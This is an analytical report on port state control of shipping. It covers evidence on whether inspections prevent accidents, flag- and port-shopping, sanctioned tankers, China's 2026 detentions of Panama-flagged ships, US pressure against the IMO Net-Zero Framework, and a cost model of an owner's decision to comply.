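A ship can have fewer deficiencies without being less likely to sink. To study accidents, researchers need data on both inspected and uninspected ships. *Ship inspection strategies* (Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp, 2011) combined data on more than 400,000 ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007 with records of casualties, port state inspections and the industry's own inspections. It found considerable potential for safety gains if port states gave more weight to the risk of a casualty when choosing ships to inspect. This suggests that inspections can prevent accidents but that inspectors were often boarding the wrong ships. It doesn't establish how many accidents the inspections of those years prevented.

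*Shipping Inspections, Detentions, and Accidents* (Heij and Knapp, 2018) raises further doubt about the existing system. The study used worldwide data from 2010 to 2014, covering 158,187 inspections, 6,458 detentions and 8,874 serious or very serious accidents. It modelled a ship's risk of detention and its risk of an accident separately. Both models could account for characteristics such as age, size, type, flag and engine builder, which reduces the selection problem by comparing ships that look similar on paper.

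Once the accident model accounted for these characteristics and for earlier accidents, a ship's history of inspections and detentions did not improve the prediction. Heij and Knapp then estimated the risk of detention and the risk of a serious accident for 71,655 ships in December 2017, and found a correlation of −0.03 between the two, which is practically zero. Older and smaller ships had a higher risk of detention, while newer and larger ships had a higher risk of a serious accident.

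Inspections may do nothing to prevent accidents, or two effects may cancel out. Inspectors may notice signs of danger that the model leaves out, such as a badly run crew, and board those ships more often. If the inspections then made the ships safer, their accident rate could end up close to the average. The study can't tell us which explanation is right, but it shows that past detentions predict future accidents poorly once other facts about the ship are known.

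Marine insurers seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. A 2018 study by the Nordic Association of Marine Insurers, reported by the shipping newspaper TradeWinds, found that among ships under 10,000 gross tons, total losses were seven to nine times higher for ships detained in the previous three years than for ships that weren't. Both findings could be right, since the insurers looked only at small ships and total losses. If they compared the two groups without adjusting for other factors, age and poor management could explain much of the difference. Insurers can still use that difference to set premiums, but judging port state control also requires knowing whether detentions made the ships less likely to be lost.

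Heij and Knapp also tested whether inspectors could choose ships better. They ranked ships using information up to December 2017 and checked the rankings against accidents in the next three months. Ranking by both accident risk and detention risk identified 30–50% more of the ships that later had serious accidents than ranking by detention risk alone, depending on how many ships inspectors could board. The test period contained only 174 such accidents, so the exact gain is uncertain.

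Knapp and a colleague later extended this work to 790,000 inspections and 50,000 incidents. According to TradeWinds, more than 70% of the ships that had serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected in the same year. In Heij and Knapp's earlier data, inspectors reached about 30% of ships in an average year. If coverage was similar in 2020 and 2021, choosing ships at random would also have missed about 70% of those that had serious incidents. This rough comparison suggests that the targeting was little better than chance at finding ships about to have an accident, though the pandemic may have disrupted inspections in those years.

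Knapp told TradeWinds that a ship's flag is not an important predictor of incidents, and that the ship's size, its age and how long its owner has been in business matter more. Port states that want to prevent accidents would therefore do better to give flags less weight when choosing which ships to inspect. But giving weight to flags also makes a registry suffer when its ships do badly. A system that ignored flags might find more of the dangerous ships while putting less pressure on the governments and companies that register them.

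The Tokyo MoU is more confident about its own results. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, a summary credited to the MoU, presents the region's falling casualty rate, and its "strong correlation" with the detention rate, as proof that the MoU has helped to eliminate substandard shipping. A correlation can't prove this. Stricter inspections might explain why casualties fell if detentions rose, but so might newer ships or better navigation equipment. If both rates fell, ships may have improved for other reasons, leaving inspectors with less to find. In Heij and Knapp's data, the share of ships with a serious accident also fell worldwide, from 2.4% a year in 2010–2014 to 1.6% in 2017.

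Detention rates, the share of inspections that end in detention, also seem to move with the shipping market. *Economic Cycles and Regulatory Compliance* (Kokosalakis, Merika and Syriopoulos, 2026) compared monthly detention rates under the Paris and Tokyo MoUs from 2010 to 2021 with the Baltic Dry Index, which tracks the price of shipping bulk cargo, and with a similar index for tankers. Detention rates tended to be higher after freight rates had been high.

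When freight rates are high, every day at sea earns more money, so owners have reason to postpone repairs and to keep old ships trading instead of scrapping them. A detention also costs them most at these times, which gives them a reason to take more care, but the study suggests that the incentive to keep ships trading may be stronger. If so, the threat of detention is least effective when freight rates are high, because breaking the rules is then more profitable.

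The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Kokosalakis and colleagues tried to separate cause from effect by using earlier values of the detention and market figures to estimate how each influenced the other. Detentions were also associated with higher freight rates afterwards, which they attribute to signals and market sentiment. But the two MoUs together detained only about 160 ships a month in 2025, out of a world fleet of more than 70,000, so detentions are unlikely to move world freight rates much. Some third factor may affect both. Several of the series may also drift over time, which can make unrelated series correlate. Kokosalakis and colleagues describe their findings as associations and note that monthly totals can't show what individual owners did.

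A more convincing study would compare ships that are inspected at different rates for reasons unrelated to their safety. Researchers could use the Paris MoU's points system, since two fairly similar ships can fall on either side of the high-risk threshold and so be inspected at different intervals. Fewer accidents among ships just above the threshold, which are inspected more often, than among those just below it would be much better evidence that inspections prevent accidents. Port states could also inspect some ships at random and compare them with the rest.

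### What an inspector can see in port

The kinds of accidents ships have may help explain why inspections have no clear effect on accidents. In Heij and Knapp's data, 24% of serious accidents were collisions, and in another 20% a ship ran aground with its engine working. These accidents often depend on how officers plan a route and keep watch. An inspector can ask to see the plan for the next voyage but can't check whether the officer on duty will follow it.

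The best-known study of compliance with pollution rules found the same difference between equipment and conduct. Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, compared two rules meant to stop tankers from deliberately discharging oil into the sea. One limited what captains could discharge, and the other required owners to install equipment. Compliance with the equipment rule was much higher, although both rules applied to the same countries over the same period and both gave owners strong economic reasons to cheat.

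The oil came from routine operations. After delivering its cargo, a tanker used to fill some of its tanks with seawater as ballast for stability and wash out others. The water mixed with oil stuck to the sides, and the captain pumped the mixture overboard before the next loading. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the oil left behind at about 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average tanker. These discharges put about twice as much oil into the sea as accidents did.

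MARPOL set three limits on discharges. The strictest capped a tanker's discharge on each voyage in ballast at 1/15,000th of its cargo capacity. For Mitchell's average tanker, that is less than 7 of the 400 tons. MARPOL also required large tankers to have segregated ballast tanks, crude oil washing, or both, depending on when they were built. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water.

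| Rule | How officials could detect a violation | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| No visible oil in discharges within 50 miles of the coast or in specially protected areas | Patrols by aircraft or naval ships | The state that detected it |
| No more than 60 litres of oil per mile elsewhere | Patrols by aircraft or naval ships | The flag state |
| No more than 1/15,000th of cargo capacity per ballast voyage | Inspection at the next loading port, where clean tanks suggest that the captain has dumped the residue | The state that detected it or the flag state |
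| Segregated ballast tanks, crude oil washing or both | Inspection in any port, or during construction | The state that detected it, which could also detain the ship |

Enforcing the first two limits required a patrol to be in the right part of the sea at the right time. Violating the third left evidence in the tanks, but only until the ship loaded again, and only inspectors in oil-exporting countries could look for it. Those countries had little to gain from delaying customers over pollution that had probably washed up elsewhere. But inspectors in any port could find missing ballast tanks on any visit. An owner who wanted to omit the tanks also had to get a shipyard to build the tanker without them and a classification society to overlook the omission.

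Cost can't explain the result, because the equipment rule was the more expensive one. Segregated ballast tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage. Handling the residue carefully to meet the discharge limits could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. But much of that saving went to the owner of the oil, so independent tanker owners carrying someone else's cargo had less reason to do this.

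Political support can't explain it either. Oil and tanker companies generally preferred the discharge limits, and most shipping states objected to the equipment rules when they negotiated them. They accepted the rules largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. The case shows that owners will follow an expensive rule their governments opposed if any port can easily detect a violation and hold the ship. It doesn't test whether an opt-out protects a ship, because these states objected during negotiations rather than formally opting out.

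The two rules differed in several ways, so it is difficult to know which difference mattered most. Missing equipment was easier to see than an illegal discharge, and the port state had a stronger penalty for it. An owner also decided only once whether to install the equipment, while a captain could break the discharge limits on every voyage. All three differences make port inspection better suited to rules about how a ship is built and equipped, such as the efficiency standard in the earlier Liberian example, than to rules on speed, watchkeeping or discharges in mid-ocean.

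Even equipment rules can depend on the crew using the equipment. Segregated ballast tanks need little cooperation, because the ship's design keeps the seawater away from the oil, but a ballast water treatment system can sit unused or broken. The Tokyo MOU reported that the most common faults its inspectors found in the joint campaign of autumn 2025 concerned the proper operation of these systems. Governments can ask crews to record what they do at sea, which gives inspectors something to check in port, but crews write these records themselves and could falsify them.

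### Changing flag or classification society

Port states judge a ship partly by its flag and by the classification society that certified it, and an owner can change both. Moving the bulk carrier in the earlier example from the Comoros register to Liberia's would halve the frequency of its routine inspections, even if the owner made no repairs.

In *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?*, Cariou and Wolff (2011) looked for evidence that owners respond to inspections by changing a ship's flag or classification society. They followed 7,500 ships through six years of inspection data and modelled the two kinds of change together, since an owner may make both for the same reasons. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change, and so were ships that had changed before.

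Owners trying to avoid inspectors would produce this pattern, but it could also have another cause. A registry may expel a ship in poor condition to protect its place on the White List, and a careful classification society may refuse to keep certifying it. The owner then has to find a less demanding registry or society. In that case the ship changes flag because the system is working as intended, at least from the first registry's point of view. We can't tell which happened from data on condition and flag changes alone. It would help to know whether ships moved to better or worse flags, and whether the owner or the registry ended the relationship.

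Inspectors look harder at ships under certain flags, and owners who expect this may choose a different flag. *Flag choice and Port State Control inspections* (Fan, Luo and Yin, 2014) therefore estimates flag choice and inspection together in a simultaneous model. A simpler comparison could confuse the effect of the flag with the effect of the type of owner it attracts.

Port states have made changing flags less useful to owners. Under the Paris MoU, the ship's record and its manager's record still count after a change of flag, and any ban stays in force. The Tokyo MoU has published quarterly lists of high-performing and under-performing companies since January 2026, after a trial in 2025. An owner can try to get around these measures by putting the ship under a new company, but that company starts without a good record.

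Owners with nothing to hide sometimes change flags too. If inspectors begin to detain ships because of a dispute with the flag state, even owners of sound ships have a reason to leave its registry, and some left Panama's for this reason in 2026.

Owners may also seek more lenient paperwork without changing registries. In October 2025, the Tokyo MoU's governing committee discussed certificates that had been extended beyond the limits in the conventions. It agreed to warn the industry and consider a common response for inspectors.

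### Choosing ports where inspectors are less strict

An owner can also keep the flag and move the ship to a different route. Knapp told TradeWinds that some of the riskiest ships end up in the Indian Ocean because better-regulated areas such as Europe and the United States have forced them out. If this is common, part of the improvement European inspectors see comes from unsafe ships leaving. European waters become safer, but the ships may be just as dangerous to their crews and to the countries they now visit.

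Inspection is uneven even within the European Union, where every country follows the same directive. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) found that member states differed significantly in how likely their inspectors were to find deficiencies and to detain a ship. Results also varied with the make-up of the inspection team. An owner might therefore get different results in two nearby ports.

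Differences between regions are larger. TradeWinds reports that some regimes don't use risk profiles at all and may aim to inspect as few as 10% of the ships from each flag in a year. *Contribution of PSC authorities to ship accident prevention* argues that most problems at inspection authorities come from a lack of resources or poor organisation. It proposes weighting each deficiency by the rigour of the authority that recorded it. A clean report from a lax port would then no longer count as much as one from a strict port.

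Detention rates can mislead as a measure of strictness, because a low rate can mean either that inspectors overlook faults or that owners don't dare to send bad ships. The Latin American regime detained ships in only 0.61% of inspections in 2023, according to TradeWinds, against more than 4% in the Tokyo MoU. The US rate was almost as low in 2025, at 0.85% (77 detentions in 8,999 safety examinations), according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026), yet Knapp counts the United States among the better-regulated areas.

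Corruption would distort the figures further. If an inspector takes a bribe to ignore a fault, the ship gets a clean record, which may also lead the next port not to inspect it. Inspectors can also invent faults to extract bribes, making sound ships look worse. Published detention rates can't show how common bribery is, because neither kind would stand out in them.

Not every owner can choose a lenient port. A ship carrying ore to a Dutch steel trader has to unload near the customer, and other European ports belong to the same inspection regime and share its records. An owner who loses access to strict ports can reduce the loss by moving the ship to a trade between lenient ones, but may earn less there or have to compete with other old ships that can't go to Europe.

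### Tankers that stay beyond the inspectors' reach

The tankers that carry oil in breach of Western sanctions, often called the shadow fleet, are the extreme case. There is no agreed count, because owners hide their control of the ships and analysts disagree about which to include. Western governments' sanctions lists name several hundred tankers, and broader estimates exceed a thousand.

When a large registry expels a sanctioned tanker, the owner can move it to an obscure registry that makes few checks. Some owners don't register the ship at all, and instead fly the flag of a country that has no record of it and carry forged certificates. In October 2025, the Tokyo MoU's committee discussed a rise in ships with fraudulent flags, registrations or certificates, and agreed to consider measures against them. Not all of these ships are oil tankers.

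Port state control's pressure on registries doesn't work when a ship flies a false flag. The country whose flag it flies never registered the ship, so it has no customer to lose and can't make the ship safer by supervising it. Inspectors in Rotterdam could discover the fraud by asking that country's maritime authority, but only if the ship called there.

A tanker can load crude at a Russian port on the Baltic, sail past Denmark and the Netherlands, and deliver the oil in India without entering the port of any active Paris MoU member. Dutch inspectors can detain a ship in port, but port state control gives them no power to board one that is passing. Coastal states have some powers over passing ships, mainly when they cause pollution, and a warship may board a vessel on the high seas if it has good reason to suspect that the vessel has no nationality. But to use these powers, a government has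 to send its own ship and risk a confrontation at sea, which is much harder than refusing to let a ship leave port.

These tankers do call at ports with inspectors. Russia is suspended from the Paris MoU but is still a full member of the Tokyo MoU. China, a major buyer of sanctioned oil, is also a full member. The Tokyo MoU keeps its inspection database in Moscow, under Russia's transport ministry. The direct link between that database and the Paris MoU's is suspended, which makes it harder to follow a ship between the two regions. However, IMO and Equasis, a public database on ships, still receive the Tokyo MoU's inspection results.

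Chinese and Russian inspectors can check a tanker against SOLAS and MARPOL like any other ship. But the conventions do not require them to enforce American and European sanctions, which are not IMO rules. China and Russia also want the trade to continue, so their inspectors have little reason to delay a tanker over a doubtful certificate. The owner can stay in business by using only ports whose governments do not object to the cargo.

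Some cooperation on safety has survived this disagreement. At the October 2025 meeting, which Chinese and Russian officials attended, the Tokyo MoU agreed to run a campaign on tankers' insurance certificates for oil pollution, as the Paris MoU had already done. The campaign could catch sanctioned tankers with worthless insurance if inspectors take it seriously.

Crude oil suits this kind of avoidance unusually well. One tanker carries one large cargo between two ports, and a discount can persuade the buyer to overlook the ship's history. A container ship that serves Shanghai, Singapore and Rotterdam on a single voyage carries goods for thousands of customers and can't drop Rotterdam without losing much of its business. A state that rejected an IMO rule could offer shipowners a similar escape only on routes where every port was willing to ignore the rule.

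## What happens when a powerful state uses port access for its own ends?

A government can use port access to enforce an agreed rule, but also to punish another country for an unrelated act or to stop other governments from adopting a rule. In 2026 China detained hundreds of Panama-flagged ships during a dispute over two port terminals. In October 2025 the United States threatened the ships of countries that supported a new climate rule for shipping. The same risks would arise if a few countries controlled access to the chips and cloud services that AI needs, and a later section covers them.

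If Dutch inspectors detain a ship for a broken lifeboat, the owner can repair the lifeboat and sail. But an owner could not have settled China's quarrel with Panama, or changed how a government voted at the IMO, by repairing a ship.

### Panama cancels a port concession

From 1997, a subsidiary of the Hong Kong conglomerate CK Hutchison ran the terminals at Balboa, at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal, and Cristóbal, at the Atlantic end. On 30 January 2026 Panama's Supreme Court struck down its concession as unconstitutional. In February the government took over the terminals and gave them to units of the European shipping groups Maersk and MSC for up to 18 months while it prepared a new tender, according to UA.News' *US Commission Urges Sanctions Authority Over China’s Detention of Panamanian Ships*.

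China's Hong Kong affairs office warned that Panama would pay "heavy prices", as The Maritime Executive's *Six States Criticize China for Detaining Panama-Flagged Ships* reports. China's transport ministry summoned Maersk and MSC to Beijing, and the state shipping company COSCO stopped calling at Balboa. Then, in March, Chinese inspectors began detaining far more Panama-flagged ships than the 2025 average of about 21 a month.

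| Month in 2026 | Panama-flagged ships detained in Chinese ports | Share of inspections of these ships that led to detention |
|---|---|---|
| January | 25 | – |
| February | 19 | – |
| March | 91 | 21% |
| April | about 160 or more (estimate) | 35% |
| May | 140 | 37% |
| June | – | 25% |
| July, to about the 23rd | 16 | 10% |

*Panama-Flagged Ships Dominate China Detentions in Sudden March Spike* (van Marle, 2026) gives the counts for the first three months, and Newsroom Panama's *China Loosens Controls on Panamanian-Flagged Ships* (2026) gives the later counts and the percentages. Both used Tokyo MoU data. The April figure is an inference from a report in The Maritime Executive, *China Denies Targeting Panama-Flagged Ships for Increased Inspections*, that Lloyd's List Intelligence, a shipping data firm, found more detentions of Panamanian ships in March and April than in all of 2025. If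 that refers to Chinese ports, the two months together had more than 250 detentions, and the peak probably came in April rather than May.

### Safety campaign or punishment?

China does not deny inspecting more Panamanian ships, but says they had been colliding with fishing boats and other vessels in Chinese waters, killing several people. Global Times' *China's port state control inspections on Panama-flagged vessels* (2026) reports figures that Lin Jian, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, gave in July. Since January, he said, Panamanian ships had made up less than 20% of foreign vessels calling at Chinese ports but had caused around 50% of the accidents and of the resulting deaths and disappearances. If both shares refer to foreign ships, a Panamanian ship's visit was about four times as likely to lead to an accident as another foreign ship's.

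That would be a good reason for more inspections, but Lin gave no totals, and 50% could mean two accidents out of four. InterManager reports that Panama replied at the IMO Council in July that the IMO's accident database held only two cases, one death from natural causes and one homicide. That count isn't conclusive either, because the database depends on governments to file reports, and the flag state often has to file them.

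The detention figures are more informative than either government's account of the accidents. Accidents could explain why inspectors boarded more Panamanian ships, but they don't easily explain why inspectors detained so many of them. Inspectors who board twice as many ships usually reach some they would otherwise have passed over as low-risk, so the share they detain should fall. In March, inspectors detained 91 Panamanian ships, 21% of those they boarded, so they must have boarded about 430. Lloyd's List Intelligence reported that this was double the usual number, so in a normal month they would have boarded about 215 and detained about one in ten. By May they were detaining more than one in three.

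Chinese inspectors had not become stricter with everyone either. They detained 46 ships under other flags in January, 26 in February and 32 in March. A government worried about collisions might reasonably be stricter with one flag, but China says it did not single out any flag. The poor condition of Panama's fleet also can't explain why the surge ended. The detention rate fell from 37% to 10% in two months, and few ships become that much safer so quickly. The two governments were negotiating the renewal of a maritime transport agreement during that time.

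China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, linked the two disputes in a speech in Panama in June. He defended the inspections as lawful and urged Panama to "correct its mistakes" over the terminals. There is less evidence of a direct order. *Statement of Chairman DiBella on China's Detention of Panama-Flagged Vessels* (DiBella, 2026) mentions "informal directives" to inspectors. It gives the personal view of DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), the regulator of shipping in American foreign trade. *FMC is "Closely Monitoring" China's Detention of Panama-Flagged Vessels*, in The Maritime Executive, reports that the South China Morning Post had earlier cited an anonymous shipping industry source who described a quiet instruction. Even without a written order, punishment for the court ruling is the more likely explanation. Many of the ships probably had real faults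 too, since most Tokyo MoU inspections find some.

A state that uses port inspections for its own ends is hard to challenge. China needed no new law or sanctions list, because its inspectors already had the power to board and detain foreign ships. An inspector who wants a reason to detain an older ship can usually find one. Each detention may look defensible on its own, so the pattern is visible only in the monthly totals.

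### What the detentions cost Panama

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which monitors trade with China for the US Congress, counted nearly 500 detentions in its annual report of 18 November 2026. More than 80 ships left Panama's registry in April and another 150 in May, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Committee Urges Sanctions Over China's Detention of Panama-Flagged Ships* (2026). The commission attributed the departures to the inspections.

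Chinese owners were the largest group to leave. The Maritime Executive's *FMC Chair Concerned China is Weaponizing Inspections of Panama-Flag Ships* reports that they moved their ships mainly to the Bahamas and the Marshall Islands. Inspectors had detained Panamanian ships run by Chinese carriers as well as foreign ones, so the campaign imposed costs on China's own companies. Owners could avoid further trouble by changing flags without repairing anything. This made the campaign a poor way to make ships safer but an effective way to hurt Panama's registry, if that was the aim.

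Panama's registry has more than 8,000 ships, so the loss of 230 was damaging but not ruinous. Some of the damage will outlast the campaign, because the Tokyo MoU grades flags on three years of inspections and the 2026 detentions will count against Panama until they drop out of the record. Shared records help port states find bad ships, but they also spread the effects of one member's abuse. Inspectors in Japan or Australia, for example, could board Panamanian ships more often because of what Chinese inspectors did.

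China did not get the terminals back for CK Hutchison. Panama kept the interim operators and still planned a new tender. In November its foreign minister confirmed that Panama had lodged a complaint with China about the detentions. It isn't clear what, if anything, Panama conceded in the talks. China imposed large costs within weeks, but there is no sign that they made Panama reverse the decision that caused the dispute.

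### A climate rule that could reach its opponents' ships

The American government threatened port restrictions before any rule existed. The IMO's Net-Zero Framework is a set of amendments to Annex VI of MARPOL. Governments approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16 and planned to adopt it that October. It would apply to ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tons, which produce over 85% of international shipping's greenhouse gas emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

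The framework limits the greenhouse gases a ship may emit per unit of energy it uses over a year. This includes emissions from producing and delivering the fuel as well as burning it, according to LISCR's *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025). The framework has two targets, one stricter than the other. A ship that misses them has to buy "remedial units", at a price that depends on how far it falls short. The money would go into a fund to reward ships that use very clean fuels and to help developing countries.

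President Trump wrote that the United States would "not adhere to" the framework "in any way", according to DieselNet (2025). As a party to Annex VI, the United States could have avoided being bound by the amendments by objecting to them. But under MARPOL's no-more-favourable-treatment clause, an American container ship in Rotterdam would still have had to comply with the framework.

The annual limit would have made an objection even less useful than usual. A ship can get around a sulphur cap by switching to cheaper fuel away from strict ports, but that would not work with a yearly average, which counts fuel wherever the ship burns it. A ship that called at Rotterdam a few times a year would have to account even for fuel burned on voyages between countries that had all rejected the framework. Its owner could complain that Dutch inspectors were regulating conduct on the other side of the world,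 as airlines complained about the EU's emissions scheme.

Enforcement would also have been harder than for most equipment rules, because an inspector can't measure a yearly average by testing the fuel in the tank. The owner would have needed verified fuel records and proof of payment for any shortfall, and a flag state that had rejected the framework would have had no duty to provide either. Owners might have had to use a classification society instead, as American owners do to show they comply with the labour convention.

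An objection would also have done little to shield the United States from the cost, because few ships in international trade fly the American flag and most American imports arrive on foreign ships. If Liberia had accepted the framework, a Liberian ship bringing goods to Houston would have had to comply whatever the United States did, and its owner would probably have passed some of the cost on to American customers. A government with a large fleet and few imports might gain something from opting out, but a large importer with a small fleet could avoid the cost only by preventing the rule from taking effect.

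### Threats before the vote

On 10 October 2025, a week before the planned vote, the US secretaries of state, energy and transportation said in a joint statement that they were considering action against countries that supported the framework. They might block ships registered in those countries from American ports and charge extra port fees on ships that those countries owned, operated or flagged. They also mentioned visa restrictions for crews, commercial and financial penalties, and sanctions on officials who sponsored climate policies of this kind.

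The threat reversed the usual logic of port state control, since American ports would have penalised ships because their governments supported an international standard. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register about 45% of the world's shipping capacity, and many of the shipowners who register there need access to American ports. By threatening ships according to their flag, the United States could therefore put pressure on much of the world fleet through a few small governments.

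Delegates were still under pressure on the last day of the meeting, 17 October, amid reports of bullying, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. Supporters began to fear that they could not win by enough votes to give the result authority. Singapore proposed a delay, and Saudi Arabia called for a vote on it (Offshore Energy, 2025). States voted 57 to 49 to adjourn the meeting for a year, and another 29 abstained or were absent, according to King & Spalding's *Impacts of Postponed IMO Vote on Global Carbon Pricing Rules on Shipping*.

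It is hard to tell how many of the 57 the threats persuaded. Oil producers had opposed the framework from the start, and other governments had doubts about its cost or wanted more time. China voted for the framework in April and for the delay in October, but it had less to fear from the United States than Liberia did. Still, the margin was only eight votes, so the threats could have affected the outcome by changing just a few votes.

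### Who has to act, and who can stay silent?

States at the October meeting also argued about how the amendments should take effect. MARPOL amendments normally go through tacit acceptance, but some states proposed explicit acceptance, which would bind only those that formally agreed. Many supported the proposal and others insisted on the usual method, according to BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association. The drafters left both options in the text.

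Under tacit acceptance, 37 of Annex VI's 111 parties would have to object to block the framework, or fewer if they had at least half of the world's tonnage. Under explicit acceptance, 74 parties with at least half the tonnage would have to formally accept it, so 38 could block it by doing nothing.

American threats would make this difference matter more. A government that feared penalties for supporting the framework could stay silent, which would count in favour of the framework under tacit acceptance but against it under explicit acceptance. Even without threats, explicit acceptance has a poor record, as the failed SOLAS amendments of the 1960s and 1970s showed.

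Explicit acceptance could also weaken enforcement in ports. If 74 governments accepted the framework and 37 never replied, those 37 could argue that they had not "declined" it and so did not count as non-parties. Costa Rica's reservation raises the same question, but this case would involve up to a third of the parties, so inspectors could be more reluctant to act against their ships.

Opponents also argued that MARPOL, as a treaty about pollution, could not contain an economic measure such as a charge on emissions. The IMO's legal division had advised that it could if the parties decided to include one. Several delegations raised the argument again in November 2026, saying that any mandatory payment fell outside Annex VI, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

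If that view prevailed, port states could not use MARPOL's equal-treatment clause, Article 5(4), to apply the charge to ships from states that refused it, because the clause covers only MARPOL's own requirements. Supporters would have to negotiate a new convention with its own equal-treatment clause and wait for enough governments to join. A fuel standard without a charge could stay in Annex VI, where Article 5(4) would apply to it.

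### The second postponement

The extraordinary session was due to resume on 4 December 2026. According to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026), a working group met for five days in late November without agreeing on a text, although most of the states that spoke still backed the framework's design. The IMO then gave the day reserved for the vote to its regular environment committee, and the extraordinary session did not resume.

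The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, saying that a divided result could complicate the later work of writing guidelines and setting up verification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). This is a serious argument, because port states can't inspect ships against a rule until governments have agreed how to measure compliance. But it also gives a determined minority a reason to keep disagreeing with the rest.

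The committee instead agreed on an outline for a new text. Governments are to negotiate it in April 2027 and could adopt it that October at the earliest, according to Arab News. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to start complying in 2030. The outline replaces the two targets with a single one that would split in two later. It would also let companies comply by investing in projects that cut shipping's emissions, an idea from a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) notes that companies might earn a return on these investments and so profit from missing their targets.

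The United States and its allies have gained more by delaying adoption than they could have by objecting to the framework. When a state objects to a rule, the rule still applies unchanged to the other parties, and the objector's ships are still held to it in foreign ports. The delay has spared every ship from the framework for at least two more years and may have weakened the version that eventually applies.

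Port states can still act alone. Since 2024 the EU has charged ships that call at its ports for some of their emissions, including part of those from voyages to and from other continents. It relies on its own law rather than MARPOL, so its measures are more open to legal challenge, and owners may face different charges in different regions. The International Chamber of Shipping wants a global measure to replace such schemes. If the IMO talks fail, the United States may have avoided a worldwide charge but encouraged several regional ones. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state at risk from rising seas, has also threatened to take the issue to international courts.

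### What remedies are there?

Most remedies for wrongful detention deal with one ship at a time. An owner can appeal in the port state's courts or claim compensation for undue delay under MARPOL. The Tokyo MoU has a review panel for disputed detentions, but it can only recommend that the port state reconsider. None of these remedies is suited to challenging a campaign in which each detention has some plausible basis and the unfairness lies in the choice of ships.

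In July, Panama told the IMO Council that its ships had accounted for more than half of all detentions in the region in one month, and that the IMO's procedures require inspectors to use objective and non-discriminatory criteria. It asked the Council to have the sub-committee on implementation examine the problem, but the IMO can't order China to release a ship.

Panama could seek a binding ruling from a tribunal under UNCLOS, which both it and China have joined and which forbids states from abusing their rights. China would probably contest the tribunal's jurisdiction, and Panama would have to prove that the safety reasons were a pretext. A case would also take too long to help the owners. Panama's case against Italy over the seizure of the tanker *Norstar* took more than three years from filing to judgment in 2019, while the surge in Chinese ports was over in about four months.

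Better use of inspection data might be more practical. Journalists used the Tokyo MoU's public records to spot the surge by 1 April, within days of the end of its first month. The MoU could require a member to explain any sudden rise in detentions of one flag's ships, and leave unexplained detentions out of that flag's grade. This would limit the damage in other countries' ports, though it would not free the detained ships. But China is a member and would have a say in any such reform.

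The US-China commission recommended a stronger response. It asked Congress to declare the detentions economic coercion, authorise the president to use sanctions and other economic measures, and order the FMC to investigate within 90 days, according to La Estrella de Panamá (2026). It also proposed referring the case to the IMO to create a formal record. The recommendations are advisory. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusations and said the United States was politicising the dispute over the terminals.

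The FMC already has powers to respond to foreign practices that harm American trade. *The Next Big FMC Investigation And Larger Capitol Hill Impacts* (Marvin, 2026), by a former managing director of the agency, explains that the FMC could restrict access to American ports, limit the cargo that Chinese-owned ships may carry or impose large fees. Such measures might deter China from trying the same thing again, but they would also be a political use of port access. In July 2026 the US ambassador told the IMO that China used its maritime power "to coerce, to intimidate, and to punish". Nine months earlier, the US had itself threatened to close its ports to ships because of how their flag states might vote.

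Legal remedies against the American threats are weaker still, partly because the United States has not joined UNCLOS. A government could complain to the WTO if American ports turned away its ships, but if it gives in to the threat, the United States never has to adopt a measure that could be challenged. Retaliation is an option mainly for countries with large markets. Panama controls one of the world's most important shipping routes, but the 1977 treaty on the canal's neutrality requires it to keep the canal open to ships of all nations on equal terms, so it could not lawfully retaliate against China by delaying Chinese ships there.

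## When is conditional access enough to make opting out pointless?

If Liberia rejects an amendment, the Greek owner of the bulk carrier in the earlier example still has to decide whether to follow it. Complying costs money every year, while ignoring the amendment costs nothing until inspectors catch the ship at a port that applies it. Comparing these costs shows how many ports must apply the amendment before Liberia's rejection is worth nothing to the owner.

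### A model of the owner's choice

Suppose the ship makes *n* port calls a year, and a share *s* of them are in ports that apply the rule. On each of those calls there is a probability *p* that inspectors board the ship, find the violation and detain it. A detention costs the owner *D* in lost earnings and extra charges, and compliance costs *c* a year. An owner who cares only about money complies when

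*s* × *n* × *p* × *D* > *c*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ship makes 20 port calls a year, faces a 10% chance of detention on each call at a port that applies the rule, and loses its owner $200,000 per detention. If every port applied the rule, the owner could expect two detentions a year, costing $400,000. If compliance costs $150,000 a year, the threshold share of calls at ports that apply the rule is 150,000 / 400,000, or 0.375. The owner therefore complies once eight of the 20 calls are at such ports, even if the ports at the other twelve calls ignore the rule.

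If compliance costs $500,000, no share is enough, because detentions cost only $400,000 a year even when every port applies the rule.

| Annual cost of compliance | Chance of detention per call | Cost of a detention | Share of calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 10% | $200,000 | 37.5% |
| $150,000 | 5% | $200,000 | 75% |
| $150,000 | 2% | $200,000 | No share is enough |
| $150,000 | 10% | $400,000 | 19% |
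| $500,000 | 10% | $200,000 | No share is enough |
| $500,000 | 10% | $400,000 | 62.5% |

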